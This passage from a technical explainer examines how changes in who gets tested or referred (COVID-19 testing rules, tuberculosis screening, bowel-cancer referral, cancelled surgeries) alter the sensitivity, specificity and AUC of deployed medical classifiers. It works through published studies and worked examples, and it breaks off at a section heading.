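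Nationally, an average of 28% of PCR tests were positive in the eight weeks before the change and 81% in the two months after it. The new rule cannot explain the whole rise, because an omicron wave was growing and the positive share was already climbing steeply before 26 May. The mix of people coming for tests had probably changed too. Visits made only for a PCR test fell from 26% of the hospital's emergency department visits in April to 5% by June. People who come only for a certificate are likely to be less ill than people who come for treatment, whether or not they are infected.

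### Blood tests in Linz

The blood-test models from Linz are classifiers, which the Dutch and Taiwanese figures do not include. The models' measured accuracy depended heavily on which patients the developers used to test them. Roland and colleagues had 70,870 cases from 2019 and counted all of them as uninfected, since nobody had yet detected the virus in Austria. They added 9,014 cases from 2020 with a PCR result, of which 1,037 were positive at some point. They evaluated six types of model in three ways.

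Their main measure was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen infected patient than to a randomly chosen uninfected one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Each comparison uses one patient from each class, so the class shares do not affect AUC, and a fixed model keeps its AUC under label shift. If the AUC falls by more than chance can explain, the inputs must have changed within at least one class.

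The table gives the results for the random forest, a model that averages many decision trees.

| Patients used for the test | Share positive | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| A random fifth of all patients, 2019 and 2020 | 1.2% | 0.965 |
| A random fifth of the patients tested in 2020 | 8.2% | 0.914 |
| All patients tested in November and December 2020, with a model trained on earlier data | 31.6% | 0.796 |

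The infected patients in the top two rows all come from 2020, so only the uninfected patients differ in kind. In the top row, most of the uninfected are hospital patients from before the pandemic, while in the middle row they are people who had been sent for a COVID-19 test. Roland and colleagues suggest that patients with characteristic symptoms have similar blood values whether or not they are infected, which makes them harder for the model to distinguish. They could not test this hypothesis directly because the models' data did not include symptoms. It is consistent with the selection formula, which predicts that a testing rule based on symptoms will fill the uninfected class with people who have other illnesses.

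About 90% of the uninfected cases came from 2019, which could inflate a model's AUC. A model that detected only the year of a blood sample would rank an infected patient above all the uninfected patients from 2019 and tie with those from 2020, giving an AUC of about 0.95. On the 2020 patients alone, it would score 0.5. The real models scored far better than 0.5 on these patients, so they had learned something about the infection. But their inputs also included clues to the year, such as the admission type and which blood values the laboratory had measured.

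The drop from 0.965 to 0.914 is therefore good evidence that the choice of negatives matters. It is weaker evidence about testing policy, because it compares two kinds of uninfected patient, not two testing rules. The pandemic also changed who came to hospital. To isolate the effect of a testing rule, the hospital would have needed to apply two rules in the same months.

The further drop to 0.796 is even harder to interpret. By November the season had changed, Austria was in a much larger wave of infection, and the hospital may have been testing different patients. The models in the bottom row also trained on fewer infected cases, roughly 230 compared with about 620 for the other rows, because only 291 of the cases before November were positive. Some of the drop may reflect this smaller training set.

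Roland and colleagues report a P value of 0.016 for each drop, from a binomial test across the six types of model. All six did worse, which would happen with probability 1/64, or 0.016, if each were independently as likely to improve as to get worse. But the six models shared the same patients, so the test gives little information about how the drop would vary in another hospital.

Two other results bear on label shift. Among infected patients, the averages and spread of the most commonly measured blood values changed during 2020. This is consistent with a changing p(x | y), though the monthly samples were small and the cause is unknown. The model's performance also did not decline steadily. When the team simulated monthly deployment, the model usually did worse than they expected from the previous month's test, but in December it did significantly better.

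### One test, with and without symptoms

Rapid antigen tests give a clearer view of the infected class. A given brand detects viral protein on a swab and uses a fixed rule to return a positive or negative result, so it can stand in for any fixed classifier. If its sensitivity changes while staff use it in the same way, the swabs from infected people must have changed.

Cochrane, which pools the results of medical studies, has reviewed rapid antigen tests for COVID-19 several times. Its 2022 review, *Rapid, point‐of‐care antigen tests for diagnosis of SARS‐CoV‐2 infection* (Dinnes, Sharma and colleagues), found an average sensitivity of 73.0% in people with symptoms and 54.7% in people without. The confidence intervals for the two sensitivity estimates are far apart. Specificity was above 99% in both groups.

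The timing of the test affected sensitivity even more than the presence of symptoms. Average sensitivity was 80.9% in the first week of symptoms and 53.8% in the second. A testing service that kept accepting anyone with symptoms could therefore still lose sensitivity if longer waits for appointments meant that more people were tested in their second week.

The November 2025 edition, by Dinnes, Berhane and colleagues (2025), covers only people without symptoms, or groups made up mainly of them. Its literature search ended in February 2022. Average sensitivity was 55.0%, based on 147 evaluations, which is almost the same as the 2022 edition found for people without symptoms from 50 evaluations. Sensitivity also varied among people without symptoms. It was 56.7% at COVID-19 test centres and about 41% to 42% in three of the four kinds of screening programme. It was 58.6% where people had a suspected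 exposure and 53.0% where anyone could get a test, but the intervals for these two estimates overlap.

Averages over many studies mix different brands, laboratories and swabbing methods. For people without symptoms, the average for individual brands ranged from 36.3% to 78.8%, even when staff followed the manufacturer's instructions. Cochrane's *How accurate are rapid antigen tests for diagnosing COVID-19?*, a summary for general readers, adds that many studies did not follow them. Comparisons at a single site avoid much of this problem.

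*Implementation and Accuracy of BinaxNOW Rapid Antigen COVID-19 Test* (Siddiqui, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2021) compared BinaxNOW with PCR in 6,099 adults at a walk-up site in Baltimore over ten testing days. BinaxNOW detected 117 of 135 infections (87%) in people with symptoms and 62 of 87 (71%) in people without. Among people with neither symptoms nor a known exposure, it detected 34 of 53 (64%). The same trained staff handled all three groups.

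The likely mechanism is viral load, the amount of virus in the sample. PCR copies the virus's genetic material in cycles, and the cycle threshold is the number of cycles needed to detect it, so a lower threshold means more virus. The median threshold was 24.5 for infected people with symptoms and 27 for those without. If each cycle doubles the material, that is a five- or sixfold difference in viral load. Among people with a threshold below 25, the antigen test found 97% of infections in those with symptoms and 95% in those without, so symptoms made almost no difference when viral load was high.

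If sensitivity depends only on viral load, the test works equally well on any two people with the same load, and people with and without symptoms differ only in how many have a high load. The Baltimore data only partly support this. When the high-load cases are subtracted from the totals, the test detected 45 of 61 infections (74%) among people with symptoms and 21 of 44 (48%) among those without. Among these remaining cases, people without symptoms may still have had lower loads. The samples are also small, and the subtraction assumes that every infected person had a recorded threshold.

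These counts make it possible to try the adjusted count on real data. Suppose the site had measured its error rates on people with symptoms and then used them to estimate prevalence among people without. The old sensitivity is 86.7% and the old false-positive rate is 6 out of 507, or 1.18%. Among the 5,418 people without symptoms, 69 tested positive, a flag rate of 1.27%. The adjusted count is then

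θ = (0.0127 − 0.0118) / (0.867 − 0.012) ≈ 0.001

or about 0.1%. PCR found 87 infections in this group, which is 1.6%, so the estimate is too low by a factor of about fifteen.

Most of this error comes from uninfected people. The false-positive rate among people without symptoms was 7 out of 5,331, or 0.13%. With that rate and the old sensitivity, the adjusted count would have been 1.3%, close to the true figure. The fall in sensitivity from 87% to 71% attracts more attention but contributes far less to the error. The old false-positive rate is uncertain because it rests on six people, and a site that relied on it would have had the same uncertainty.

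### When symptoms made no difference

The gap in sensitivity between people with and without symptoms does not always appear. Sun, Vaeth and colleagues (2022), in *High Sensitivity and NPV for BinaxNOW Rapid Antigen Test in Children*, studied the same brand at the same Baltimore site between May and December 2021, when the delta variant had become dominant. The test detected 24 of 26 infections in children with symptoms (92.3%) and 25 of 27 in children without (92.6%). The mean cycle thresholds of the two groups, 27 and 28.6, were not statistically significantly different.

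The viral-load explanation predicts this result. If infected children carry similar amounts of virus with and without symptoms, extending testing to those without symptoms does not change the relevant inputs. But the study had so few infections that each confidence interval runs from about 75% to 99%, so it could have missed a gap as large as the one in adults. The thresholds also cannot be compared directly with the adult figures, which are medians from an earlier phase of the pandemic.

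The false-positive rate may not have been constant even here. The test wrongly flagged 9 of 264 uninfected children with symptoms (3.4%) and 10 of 729 without (1.4%), though these numbers are also small. Sun and colleagues suggest that other respiratory viruses may trigger the test, and children with symptoms are more likely to have one. A deployer who checked only sensitivity would conclude that opening the site to children without symptoms was harmless, but the adjusted count could still be wrong if the false-positive rate changed.

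### Voices, coughs and the symptoms behind them

An antigen test detects the virus, whereas a machine-learning model can use anything in its inputs that correlates with infection. Recruitment can make ordinary symptoms correlate with infection much more strongly than they do in the population. Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2023), in *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, investigated this for models that classify recordings of people coughing, breathing or speaking. By July 2022 they had found 93 papers on such models, 44 of which reported an AUC or similar score above 0.90.

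The team collected recordings from 67,842 people with PCR results, 23,514 of them infected. Some volunteers came from NHS Test and Trace, England's public testing service, where the vast majority of people were tested because they had reported symptoms. Others came from REACT, a survey that tested random samples of the population and supplied a larger proportion of uninfected people. Infected volunteers had therefore probably come through a service that mainly tested people with symptoms, while uninfected volunteers were more likely to have been tested regardless of how they felt.

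As a result, symptoms and infection had a correlation of 0.66 among participants. Coppock and colleagues estimate that it would be 0.15 in a random sample of a population in which 2% are infected. Part of this difference is consistent with label shift, because the correlation also depends on the share of people who are infected. Suppose 65% of infected people and 20% of uninfected people have symptoms, as in one of the paper's simulations. With those rates fixed, the correlation rises from about 0.15 when 2% are infected to about 0.45 when 35% are infected, as in the study. The remaining increase to 0.66 requires symptoms to become more common among the infected, rarer among the uninfected, or both.

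The best audio model had an AUC of 0.846 when the team split the volunteers at random into training and test groups. The AUC fell to 0.619 on a matched test set, in which each of the 907 infected people was paired with an uninfected person of the same age band, gender, recruitment route and symptoms. The two figures come from models trained on different data, so the drop may not be due to the test set alone. However, training on matched data raised the AUC on the matched test set only slightly, to 0.635.

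Most of the apparent performance had come from features such as symptoms that a questionnaire could have recorded. The rest may not have come from the sound of COVID-19 either. In an exploratory check on a simpler audio model, the team replaced each infected person's recording with the most similar one from an uninfected person. If the model had been detecting the disease, the AUC should have dropped from 0.60 to 0.50. It dropped only to 0.55, which suggests that unmeasured differences between the groups contributed.

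Infected people have symptoms more often than uninfected people, so no clinic has an intake like the matched set. Coppock and colleagues estimated accuracy in use with a test set that imitated the general population, in which 65% of infected people and 20% of uninfected people had symptoms. The audio model scored 0.733. A model that used only reported symptoms and personal details such as age scored 0.757, and combining audio with this information raised the score to 0.787.

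The comparison between AUCs of 0.733 and 0.619 is more useful for a deployer. Both come from an audio model trained on the same data, and the virus and recording method were also the same. The test sets differ chiefly in how symptoms are distributed within the two classes, so this is close to a controlled test of selection, which changed the AUC by more than 0.1. The team also varied the share of uninfected people with symptoms from 10% to 30%, and every model became less useful as that share rose. A rule that sent more people with colds to the classifier would have the same effect.

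### Cough models over time

Coppock and colleagues changed the mix deliberately. In *A Comprehensive Drift-Adaptive Framework for Sustaining Model Performance in COVID-19 Detection*, Ganitidis, Athanasiou and colleagues (2025) instead studied how cough models performed as new recordings came in. They used two crowdsourced collections of volunteers' own recordings, training a model on the earlier 70% of each and testing it on the later 30%. In the COVID-19 Sounds collection, the AUC fell from 69.1% on held-out early recordings to 60.7% on the later ones. In Coswara, it fell from 66.8% to 59.7%.

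The share of recordings from infected people rose from 43% to 64% in COVID-19 Sounds and from 12% to 80% in Coswara. No general population had 80% of its members infected at once, so the mix of people contributing recordings to Coswara must have changed. A change in class shares cannot lower the AUC by itself, so the coughs within the classes must also have differed. But the study does not establish that recruitment caused this difference, because new variants, vaccination and different recording conditions could also have changed how an infected person's cough sounded.

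Ganitidis and colleagues also point out that the choice of measure can mislead. On Coswara, the model's F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct, was much higher on the later recordings even though the model had become worse at separating the classes. When four in five people are infected, most flags are correct even if the classifier is poor.

### Selection by the people who prepare the data

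Selection continues after testing, when researchers decide which records belong in a dataset. Haghighathoseini (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Cohort Selection Criteria*, built 16 overlapping cohorts from one large collection of American hospital records by varying four decisions. Two of these decisions were whether to require a positive laboratory test for COVID-19 or accept a diagnosis code, and whether to drop records without an exact admission time. Models trained and tested across these cohorts had AUCs from 0.70 to 0.77 for logistic regression and from 0.63 to 0.86 for gradient boosting, a method that builds decision trees one after another.

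The admission-time decision affected the results most consistently. This selection step has no medical purpose, but it can still change the mix of patients if some hospitals or departments record times more carefully than others. The highest AUC for gradient boosting in an expanded set of 64 cohorts was only 0.78, even though by its description that set should include the original 16, so the exact ranges may be unreliable.

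The evidence is also indirect because the models predicted death in hospital, not infection, and the decisions concerned how to handle records rather than access to tests. Haghighathoseini left out patients diagnosed before August 2020, partly because the availability of testing was changing so quickly then. A researcher can exclude an unstable period, but a hospital running a classifier in spring 2020 had to use it on whichever patients the testing rules at the time let through.

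## New screening programmes, referral rules and admission policies

Health services also change a classifier's intake for reasons other than a shortage of tests. They invite people who feel well to screening, ask family doctors to order an extra test before a referral, or stop admitting patients for planned operations. A deployer can often predict from the policy alone which patients will enter or leave the intake. Measuring the effect on a classifier is harder because other things usually change at the same time.

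### Tuberculosis X-rays in the clinic and in the community

A clinic receives people who felt ill or whose doctor was worried about them, while a screening programme invites people by age or address. Screening therefore finds disease at an earlier stage, often in people without symptoms. Most of its negatives are healthy, whereas many of the clinic's negatives have some other lung disease. Within both classes, a clinic is much more likely to receive people with symptoms than people without, while a screening programme is about equally likely to receive either. The ratio of the two settings' selection probabilities therefore varies within each class, and the label shift assumption fails. If early disease is harder to detect and healthy lungs are easier to recognise, sensitivity and the false-positive rate should both be lower in screening.

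Tuberculosis programmes use the same software in both settings. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software scores each chest X-ray for signs of the disease, and staff ask people who score above a cut-off for a sputum sample. Qin, Ahmed and colleagues (2020), in *Can artificial intelligence (AI) be used to accurately detect tuberculosis (TB)*, tested five CAD products on 23,954 people who came to three tuberculosis centres in Dhaka, Bangladesh. Of these people, 98.4% had at least one symptom, and about three quarters were referred by a public or private provider. Everyone gave sputum for Xpert, a genetic test for the bacteria, whatever their X-ray showed, and 15.3% tested positive.

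Since March 2021, the World Health Organization (WHO) has recommended CAD in place of human readers for people aged 15 and over, both for screening and for patients with symptoms. *PET–CT benchmarked detection and 5-year progression of asymptomatic tuberculosis* (2026) reports that about half of the people with undiagnosed tuberculosis in community surveys had no symptoms, and that many high-priority countries are expanding screening that does not depend on symptoms. *Clinical outcomes of participants of a TB prevalence survey* (2025) cites a proposal to screen the general population wherever at least 0.5% of people have the disease.

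In *Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey*, Qin, Van der Walt and colleagues (2024) tested 12 products on X-rays from South Africa's national survey of 2017 to 2019. Survey staff screened 35,191 people and asked for sputum from the 9,066 who had symptoms or an abnormal X-ray. The researchers then selected all 258 people with confirmed tuberculosis and usable data, and a random 516 of those without tuberculosis.

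Both studies tested the same version of three of the products. For each product, the table gives the cut-off (from 0 to 1) needed to find about 90% of cases and the specificity at that cut-off.

| Product | Cut-off, Dhaka | Cut-off, South Africa | Specificity, Dhaka | Specificity, South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAD4TB | about 0.50 | 0.03 | 72.9% | 55.7% |
| qXR | about 0.60 | 0.18 | 74.3% | 62.3% |
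| Lunit | about 0.60 | 0.07 | 67.2% | 67.7% |

The cut-off for 90% sensitivity depends only on the distribution of scores among people with tuberculosis. Under label shift it would be the same in Dhaka and South Africa, but it was far lower in South Africa for all three products. At the Dhaka cut-off of 0.50, CAD4TB would have found only 64.0% of the South African cases. *Symptom-agnostic endpoints in tuberculosis vaccine efficacy trials* (2026) cites a systematic review for a similar figure, a CAD sensitivity of 62% for tuberculosis with or without symptoms.

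Lunit's software separated the two classes about equally well in Dhaka (AUC 0.886) and South Africa (AUC 0.902). A deployer who compared only the AUCs would have kept the old cut-off and missed many more cases. AUC depends on how patients' scores rank against each other, so it can stay the same while scores fall in both classes.

Factors other than selection may also have contributed to these differences. At least 18% of the South African participants had HIV, which may change how tuberculosis looks on an X-ray. The studies also defined cases differently. In South Africa, 61 of the 258 cases had a positive culture without a positive Xpert result, and the Dhaka study would have counted such people as negative.

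A comparison within one country removes some of these differences. *Diagnosing asymptomatic tuberculosis* (2026) describes a pooled analysis of five South African community studies, in which the same version of CAD4TB had an AUC of 0.85 among people with symptoms and 0.79 among people without. At 90% sensitivity, its specificity was 44.9%, lower than in the national survey. This is better evidence that people without symptoms are harder to classify, though the two groups could also differ in age or HIV status.

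### How the survey's testing rule shaped its results

The South African survey did not produce the healthy negatives expected from screening. With the cut-off at 0.5, specificity was higher among people with symptoms than among people without, probably because of the rule for taking sputum. All 221 people in the sample who had neither tuberculosis nor symptoms were included because a doctor had judged their X-ray abnormal. Many of the 295 people who had symptoms but not tuberculosis had clear lungs, which the software rarely flags.

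The same rule reversed the usual relation between symptoms and disease. Only 43% of people with tuberculosis reported symptoms, compared with 57% of those without it. This happened because people with normal X-rays could enter the sample only if they had symptoms, and most of them did not have tuberculosis. *Symptoms and selection bias* (1989) warned that diagnostic routines in specialist care can create relations between symptoms and diseases that do not exist in unselected people. A model trained on this sample with symptoms as an input could learn to treat them as evidence against tuberculosis.

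Qin and colleagues expect sensitivity and specificity to be higher in the survey sample than in the whole population. This is reasonable for sensitivity, because the sample left out people whose tuberculosis caused neither symptoms nor an abnormal X-ray. But specificity seems more likely to be lower in the sample, because it also left out some 26,000 people without symptoms whose X-rays looked normal to a doctor, and software would probably give most of them low scores.

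Many other studies have the same gap. According to *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds* (2025), most evaluations of CAD either enrolled people with symptoms or offered sputum tests to people without symptoms only if their X-rays looked suspicious. *A multi-country head-to-head accuracy comparison* (2026) covers seven countries but includes only outpatients who had been coughing for at least two weeks.

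In a programme in rural South Africa, staff used scores from the chest X-ray software CAD4TB to help decide whom to test for tuberculosis. They took sputum from people without symptoms only if the score was above a low cut-off of 25 out of 100. *Computer-aided interpretation of chest radiography reveals the spectrum of tuberculosis* (2021) reports that 99 of 9,914 people had confirmed tuberculosis and that 78.8% of these had no symptoms. Because of the testing rule, every symptomless case in the results scored above 25, and the data cannot show how many symptomless people with tuberculosis scored lower.

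The false-positive rate is also uncertain, because a routine sputum test can miss early disease and make a correct alarm look false. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Chest X-ray Computer-Aided Detection Software* followed 483 people in South Africa who lived with a tuberculosis patient. More than 30% of those who scored above the recommended cut-offs but had a negative routine sputum test were later found to have the disease, either through more thorough sputum tests or during the following years. Screening brings in more early disease than a clinic does, so this error is probably larger in screening.

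WHO recommends that programmes calibrate the cut-off for each population rather than use the same one everywhere. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) develops a way to do this within a running community programme in Manila.

### The second round of screening

A screening programme changes its own intake even if it keeps inviting the same people. The first round finds disease that has built up over several years, and treatment removes those cases. The next round finds mostly disease that has begun since, along with cases the first round missed.

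Suppose ten slow-growing and ten fast-growing cases of a disease begin each year in a population of 10,000. Slow cases last four years before the person sees a doctor about symptoms, and fast ones last one year. Before screening starts, 40 slow cases and ten fast ones are undiagnosed at any time. The classifier flags half of cases in their first year and 90% of older ones.

At the first round, 20 of the 50 cases are in their first year and 30 are older. The classifier flags 10 of the first-year cases and 27 of the older ones, a sensitivity of 74%. Doctors treat these 37 people. A year later, 20 new cases have begun. Of the 13 cases that the first round missed, six have gone to a doctor with symptoms and seven remain, all now more than a year old. At the same detection rates, the classifier flags 10 of the new cases and an expected 6.3 of the older ones, so its sensitivity drops to 60%. It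 might drop further, because the cases missed in the first round may be of a kind that the classifier tends to miss.

The first screening round acts as a selection step in the selection formula. It is more likely to remove cases that the classifier detects easily, so p(x | y) changes among the remaining cases even if the invitation rule stays the same.

In this example, the true prevalence falls from 50 to 27 per 10,000. If the false-positive rate stays at 5%, adjusting the count with the first round's sensitivity gives 22 per 10,000, which makes the programme look more successful than it was.

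People the programme has cured can push the estimate the other way. Tuberculosis often leaves scars on the lungs, which CAD software can wrongly flag as active disease. In the South African survey, qXR with a cut-off of 0.5 had a specificity of 87.3% among people with no history of tuberculosis and 37.3% among former patients. If the 37 treated people return for the second round and the classifier flags 63% of them, the adjusted count would be about 53 per 10,000, and a programme that had nearly halved the disease would appear to have had no effect.

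The real effect is probably smaller, because the figure for former patients comes from people with symptoms or abnormal X-rays, and early treatment may leave fewer scars. With only 10,000 people, chance variation in the number of false positives would hide errors of this size. A national programme with millions of participants would have much less random error, so a biased estimate could look precise.

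### A doctor's referral before the test

A family doctor's decision about which patients to send to a hospital works like an earlier test. Knottnerus (1985), in *Interpretation of diagnostic data*, noted that referral can change the predictive value of symptoms and test results and distort the links between symptoms and diagnoses. In *The Effects of Disease Verification and Referral*, Knottnerus (1987) assumed that symptoms influence who consults a doctor and who has a diagnosis confirmed, while the still unknown disease has no direct influence. He showed that such selection also affects sensitivity and specificity.

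The formula for two tests that tend to make the same mistakes gives a rough estimate of the effect. Suppose a doctor refers 80% of patients with a disease and 20% of those without it, and the covariance between referral and the classifier's result is 0.03 in each group. Among referred patients, the classifier's sensitivity rises by 0.03 / 0.80, or about 4 percentage points, and its false-positive rate rises by 0.03 / 0.20, or 15 points. The change is larger among people without the disease, as it was with the swab and the X-ray.

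Evidence from many diagnostic tests partly agrees with this prediction. Referral usually raises prevalence, so researchers have compared accuracy between studies with high and low prevalence. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (2016) summarises an analysis of 23 meta-analyses, a third of which had a statistically significant association between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity. On average, specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each percentage point increase in prevalence. A rise in prevalence from 10% to 30% would correspond to a fall of 2 to 10 points in specificity. Sensitivity followed no consistent pattern, and in some of the meta-analyses the changes reached 40 points.

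Murad, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*, repeated the analysis with 6,909 studies from 552 meta-analyses and found an association for sensitivity as well. They divided the studies in each meta-analysis into quarters by prevalence. The odds that a test detected a true case were 1.47 times as high in the highest quarter as in the lowest, and the odds that it correctly cleared a person without the disease were 0.47 times as high. A test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity in the lowest quarter would therefore have about 85% and 81% in the highest. Its false-positive rate would nearly double, from 10% to 19%, so the larger change is again among people without the disease.

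Prevalence cannot cause these differences by itself, because each rate is calculated within a single class. Murad and colleagues suggest that prevalence is a proxy for how severe the patients' disease is. They also mention errors in the reference test, whose effect on measured accuracy can vary with prevalence. Their results therefore support the idea that the mix of patients within each class differs between studies, but do not isolate the effect of referral.

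*Variation in sensitivity and specificity of diverse diagnostic tests across health-care settings* (Vijfschagt, Burger and colleagues, 2025) examined 13 tests that researchers had studied in both referred and unreferred patients. None of the tests had the expected pattern of lower sensitivity and higher specificity in unreferred patients. In that group, seven tests had higher sensitivity and lower specificity, four were lower on both measures, and two were higher on both.

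Part of the explanation may be that many of these tests depend on human judgement. Seven of the 13 were signs or symptoms, such as a change in bowel habit or the look of a mole. Vijfschagt and colleagues suggest that a family doctor who fears missing a cancer counts borderline signs as positive, which raises sensitivity and lowers specificity before referral. Software with a fixed cut-off does not do this, so these seven tests are a poor guide to how a classifier would behave.

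Laboratory tests are a closer match, but their performance varied too. Tests for calprotectin, a marker of gut inflammation in stool, were 7 or 11 percentage points less sensitive before referral, depending on the cut-off. Rapid influenza tests were 21 points more sensitive before referral, possibly because hospital patients are further into their illness and carry less virus, as with the COVID-19 antigen tests. Rapid tests for streptococcal throat infection performed about the same before and after referral. Only a few studies were available for some tests, and they compared different patients in different places, so some of the variation may have other causes.

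The Dhaka data avoid some of these problems, because the software stayed fixed and read X-rays of both walk-in and referred patients from the same centres. All five products distinguished people with tuberculosis from those without it better among walk-ins than among referred patients, except that Lunit's showed no difference between walk-ins and referrals from public facilities. This fits the idea that referred patients without tuberculosis resemble those who have it. But all five products also did worse in older people and in people with past tuberculosis, and Qin and colleagues did not separate the effects of age and past tuberculosis from the effect of how patients arrived.

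### A stool test before urgent bowel-cancer referral

In August 2023 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which issues clinical guidance in England, recommended that family doctors use a faecal immunochemical test to decide which patients with symptoms of possible bowel cancer to refer urgently. The test measures blood in a stool sample, and the cut-off for referral is 10 micrograms of haemoglobin per gram of stool. Before the change, many patients qualified for urgent referral on their age and symptoms alone.

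Many of the referred patients have a colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. During the procedure, some hospitals run a model that marks possible polyps, growths that can turn into cancer, on the video. The new rule selects patients by blood in the stool, a variable the model does not receive. Cancers and large polyps tend to bleed more than small or flat polyps, so this variable is related to what the camera shows. By the reasoning about hidden selection variables, both the label-shift and covariate-shift assumptions should fail.

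Suppose that under the old rule 250 patients with polyps reach colonoscopy, 50 with a large polyp and 200 with only small ones. The model detects 97% of the large polyps and 85% of the small ones, for an overall sensitivity of 87%. If the stool test is positive for 70% of the patients with a large polyp and 15% of the others, then 35 patients with a large polyp and 30 with only small ones reach colonoscopy under the new rule. Overall sensitivity rises to 91%, although the model has not changed. A hospital that installed a new version of the model in the same month might attribute the improvement to the software.

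More of the patients without polyps would have another source of bleeding, such as haemorrhoids or an inflamed bowel, and the model might mistake inflamed tissue for a polyp. This effect is probably weaker than it would be for a classifier that gives one answer per patient, because the polyp model analyses individual video frames and most frames of any colonoscopy show normal bowel.

A new rule for urgent referrals does not directly affect people who have colonoscopies because of a screening result or to follow up earlier polyps, so the size of the overall change depends on how many patients arrive by these routes. A hospital that records the reason for each colonoscopy can check whether the model's results changed only among patients referred with symptoms.

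### Sepsis alerts when planned operations stopped

Admission policies can change a classifier's intake within days. In spring 2020, American hospitals cancelled planned operations to make room for COVID-19 patients. Many of these hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which scores inpatients for signs of sepsis and alerts staff when the score is high. Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the alerts in four health systems, including at most one per patient per day. They aligned the hospitals' data by the date of each hospital's first COVID-19 case.

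| Week starting, in days from the first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| −21 | 10,159 | 953 | 9.4% |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9.4% |
| 7 | 8,593 | 911 | 10.6% |
| 14 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15.2% |
| 21 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 20.5% |
| 35 | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23.0% |

From the week starting three weeks before the first case to the week starting three weeks after it, the number of patients fell by 35%, alerts rose by 43%, and the share of patients with an alert more than doubled. Wong and colleagues attribute the higher share to the cancelled operations and to more severe illness among the remaining patients.

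The cancellations can explain only part of the rise in the share of patients with alerts. If none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, there would have been the same 953 alerts among 6,634 patients, or 14.4%. The actual share was 20.5%. There were also 410 more alerts per day, which must have come from patients who were newly admitted, had become sicker or were staying longer, because removing patients cannot add alerts.

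The weekly figures suggest that selection affected alerts before changes in patients' illnesses did. In the week after the first COVID-19 case, the hospitals had 1,237 fewer patients but only ten fewer alerts a day. If the missing patients had triggered alerts as often as everyone else, there would have been about 116 fewer alerts a day. The small fall is consistent with hospitals mainly losing patients with planned operations, who were relatively well, though early COVID-19 admissions could have hidden a larger fall. Between the weeks starting on days 14 and 35, the number of patients fell by only 5% while alerts rose by 44%. A change in the remaining patients' illnesses is a more plausible cause of that rise than selection.

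Many of the extra alerts may have been correct. Shappell, Klompas and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality*, found sepsis associated with the virus in 28.2% of COVID-19 admissions at five Massachusetts hospitals between March 2020 and November 2022. Wong and colleagues did not measure how many of the alerts were correct. They add that even correct alerts could be a poor fit, because hospitals had designed many of their sepsis procedures for bacterial infections.

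The loss of surgical patients would have distorted a monitor's estimate of sepsis prevalence even without COVID-19. Suppose 400 of 10,000 inpatients have sepsis and the model flags 60% of them. It also flags 2% of the 3,500 patients without sepsis who are in hospital for planned operations, and 10% of the other 6,100 without sepsis. That makes 920 alerts and an overall false-positive rate of 7.1%. Without the surgical patients, there are 850 alerts among 6,500 people. Adjusting that count with the old 60% and 7.1% rates gives an estimated prevalence of 11.3%, or about 740 patients with sepsis, when the actual number is still 400.

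The University of Michigan, one of the four health systems, paused its alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported too many of them. The pause came between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, when the share of patients with an alert was rising steeply. Across the 24 hospitals, the share generally rose in the larger ones, but changes varied more among the smaller ones. A monitor that pooled all the hospitals could therefore have missed a problem in some of them.

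### The view that accuracy belongs to the test

Many doctors learn that a test's predictive values depend on prevalence while its sensitivity and specificity do not. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* (2021) calls sensitivity and specificity "inherently stable measures", but says that they may vary in practice with study design and population. Murad and colleagues trace the belief to the usual table of test results against true disease, in which doubling the number of people with the disease doubles both the correct and the missed diagnoses, so sensitivity stays the same.

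The arithmetic is right, but only if the added people are like those already in the table, which is the label-shift assumption again.

A classifier's accuracy can stay fixed when a policy changes who is tested, as with the testing lottery and the swab whose errors were unrelated to the X-ray. Accuracy is also nearly fixed when a test works about equally well on everyone in a class, because the mix of people within that class then hardly matters. The streptococcal throat tests may be an example. High specificity alone does not make it safe to assume that accuracy is fixed, as the antigen tests in Baltimore showed.

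A fixed version of CAD4TB gives a particular X-ray the same score in Dhaka and in South Africa, because the score depends only on the software and the image. Sensitivity and specificity are averages of the test's responses over groups of people, so they change with the group tested.

A test's accuracy can differ enough between groups of patients to alter a diagnosis. The positive likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate, is the factor by which a positive result multiplies the odds of disease. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* cites an exercise test for coronary artery disease with a ratio of 17.0 in people whose systolic blood pressure was between 100 and 140, and 3.8 in people with higher pressure. If a patient has a 20% chance of disease before the test, a positive result raises it to 81% in the first group and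 49% in the second. A clinic that began to accept mainly people with high blood pressure would have to trust a positive result much less, even if it ran the test as before.

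## Triage by an upstream model

A health service can also use software to select which patients a classifier receives. An **upstream model** scores every case, and only the cases on one side of a cut-off go on to the classifier. Tuberculosis programmes already use X-ray software to decide who should give sputum, and a laboratory could run a second model on images of that sputum.

An upstream model with a fixed cut-off passes every case on one side of the cut-off and none on the other, which removes a whole end of the score distribution. Referral by doctors is less strict because they make exceptions, so a few people with almost any set of symptoms reach the hospital. The upstream model and the deployed classifier also often rely on the same signs of disease. Both give a clear X-ray a low score, so the upstream model mostly removes negatives that the classifier would have cleared anyway.

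If the second model took the upstream score as an input, p(y | x) would stay the same for the cases that get through. The second model's sensitivity and false-positive rate could still change, as they can under any covariate shift.

### Two correlated scores

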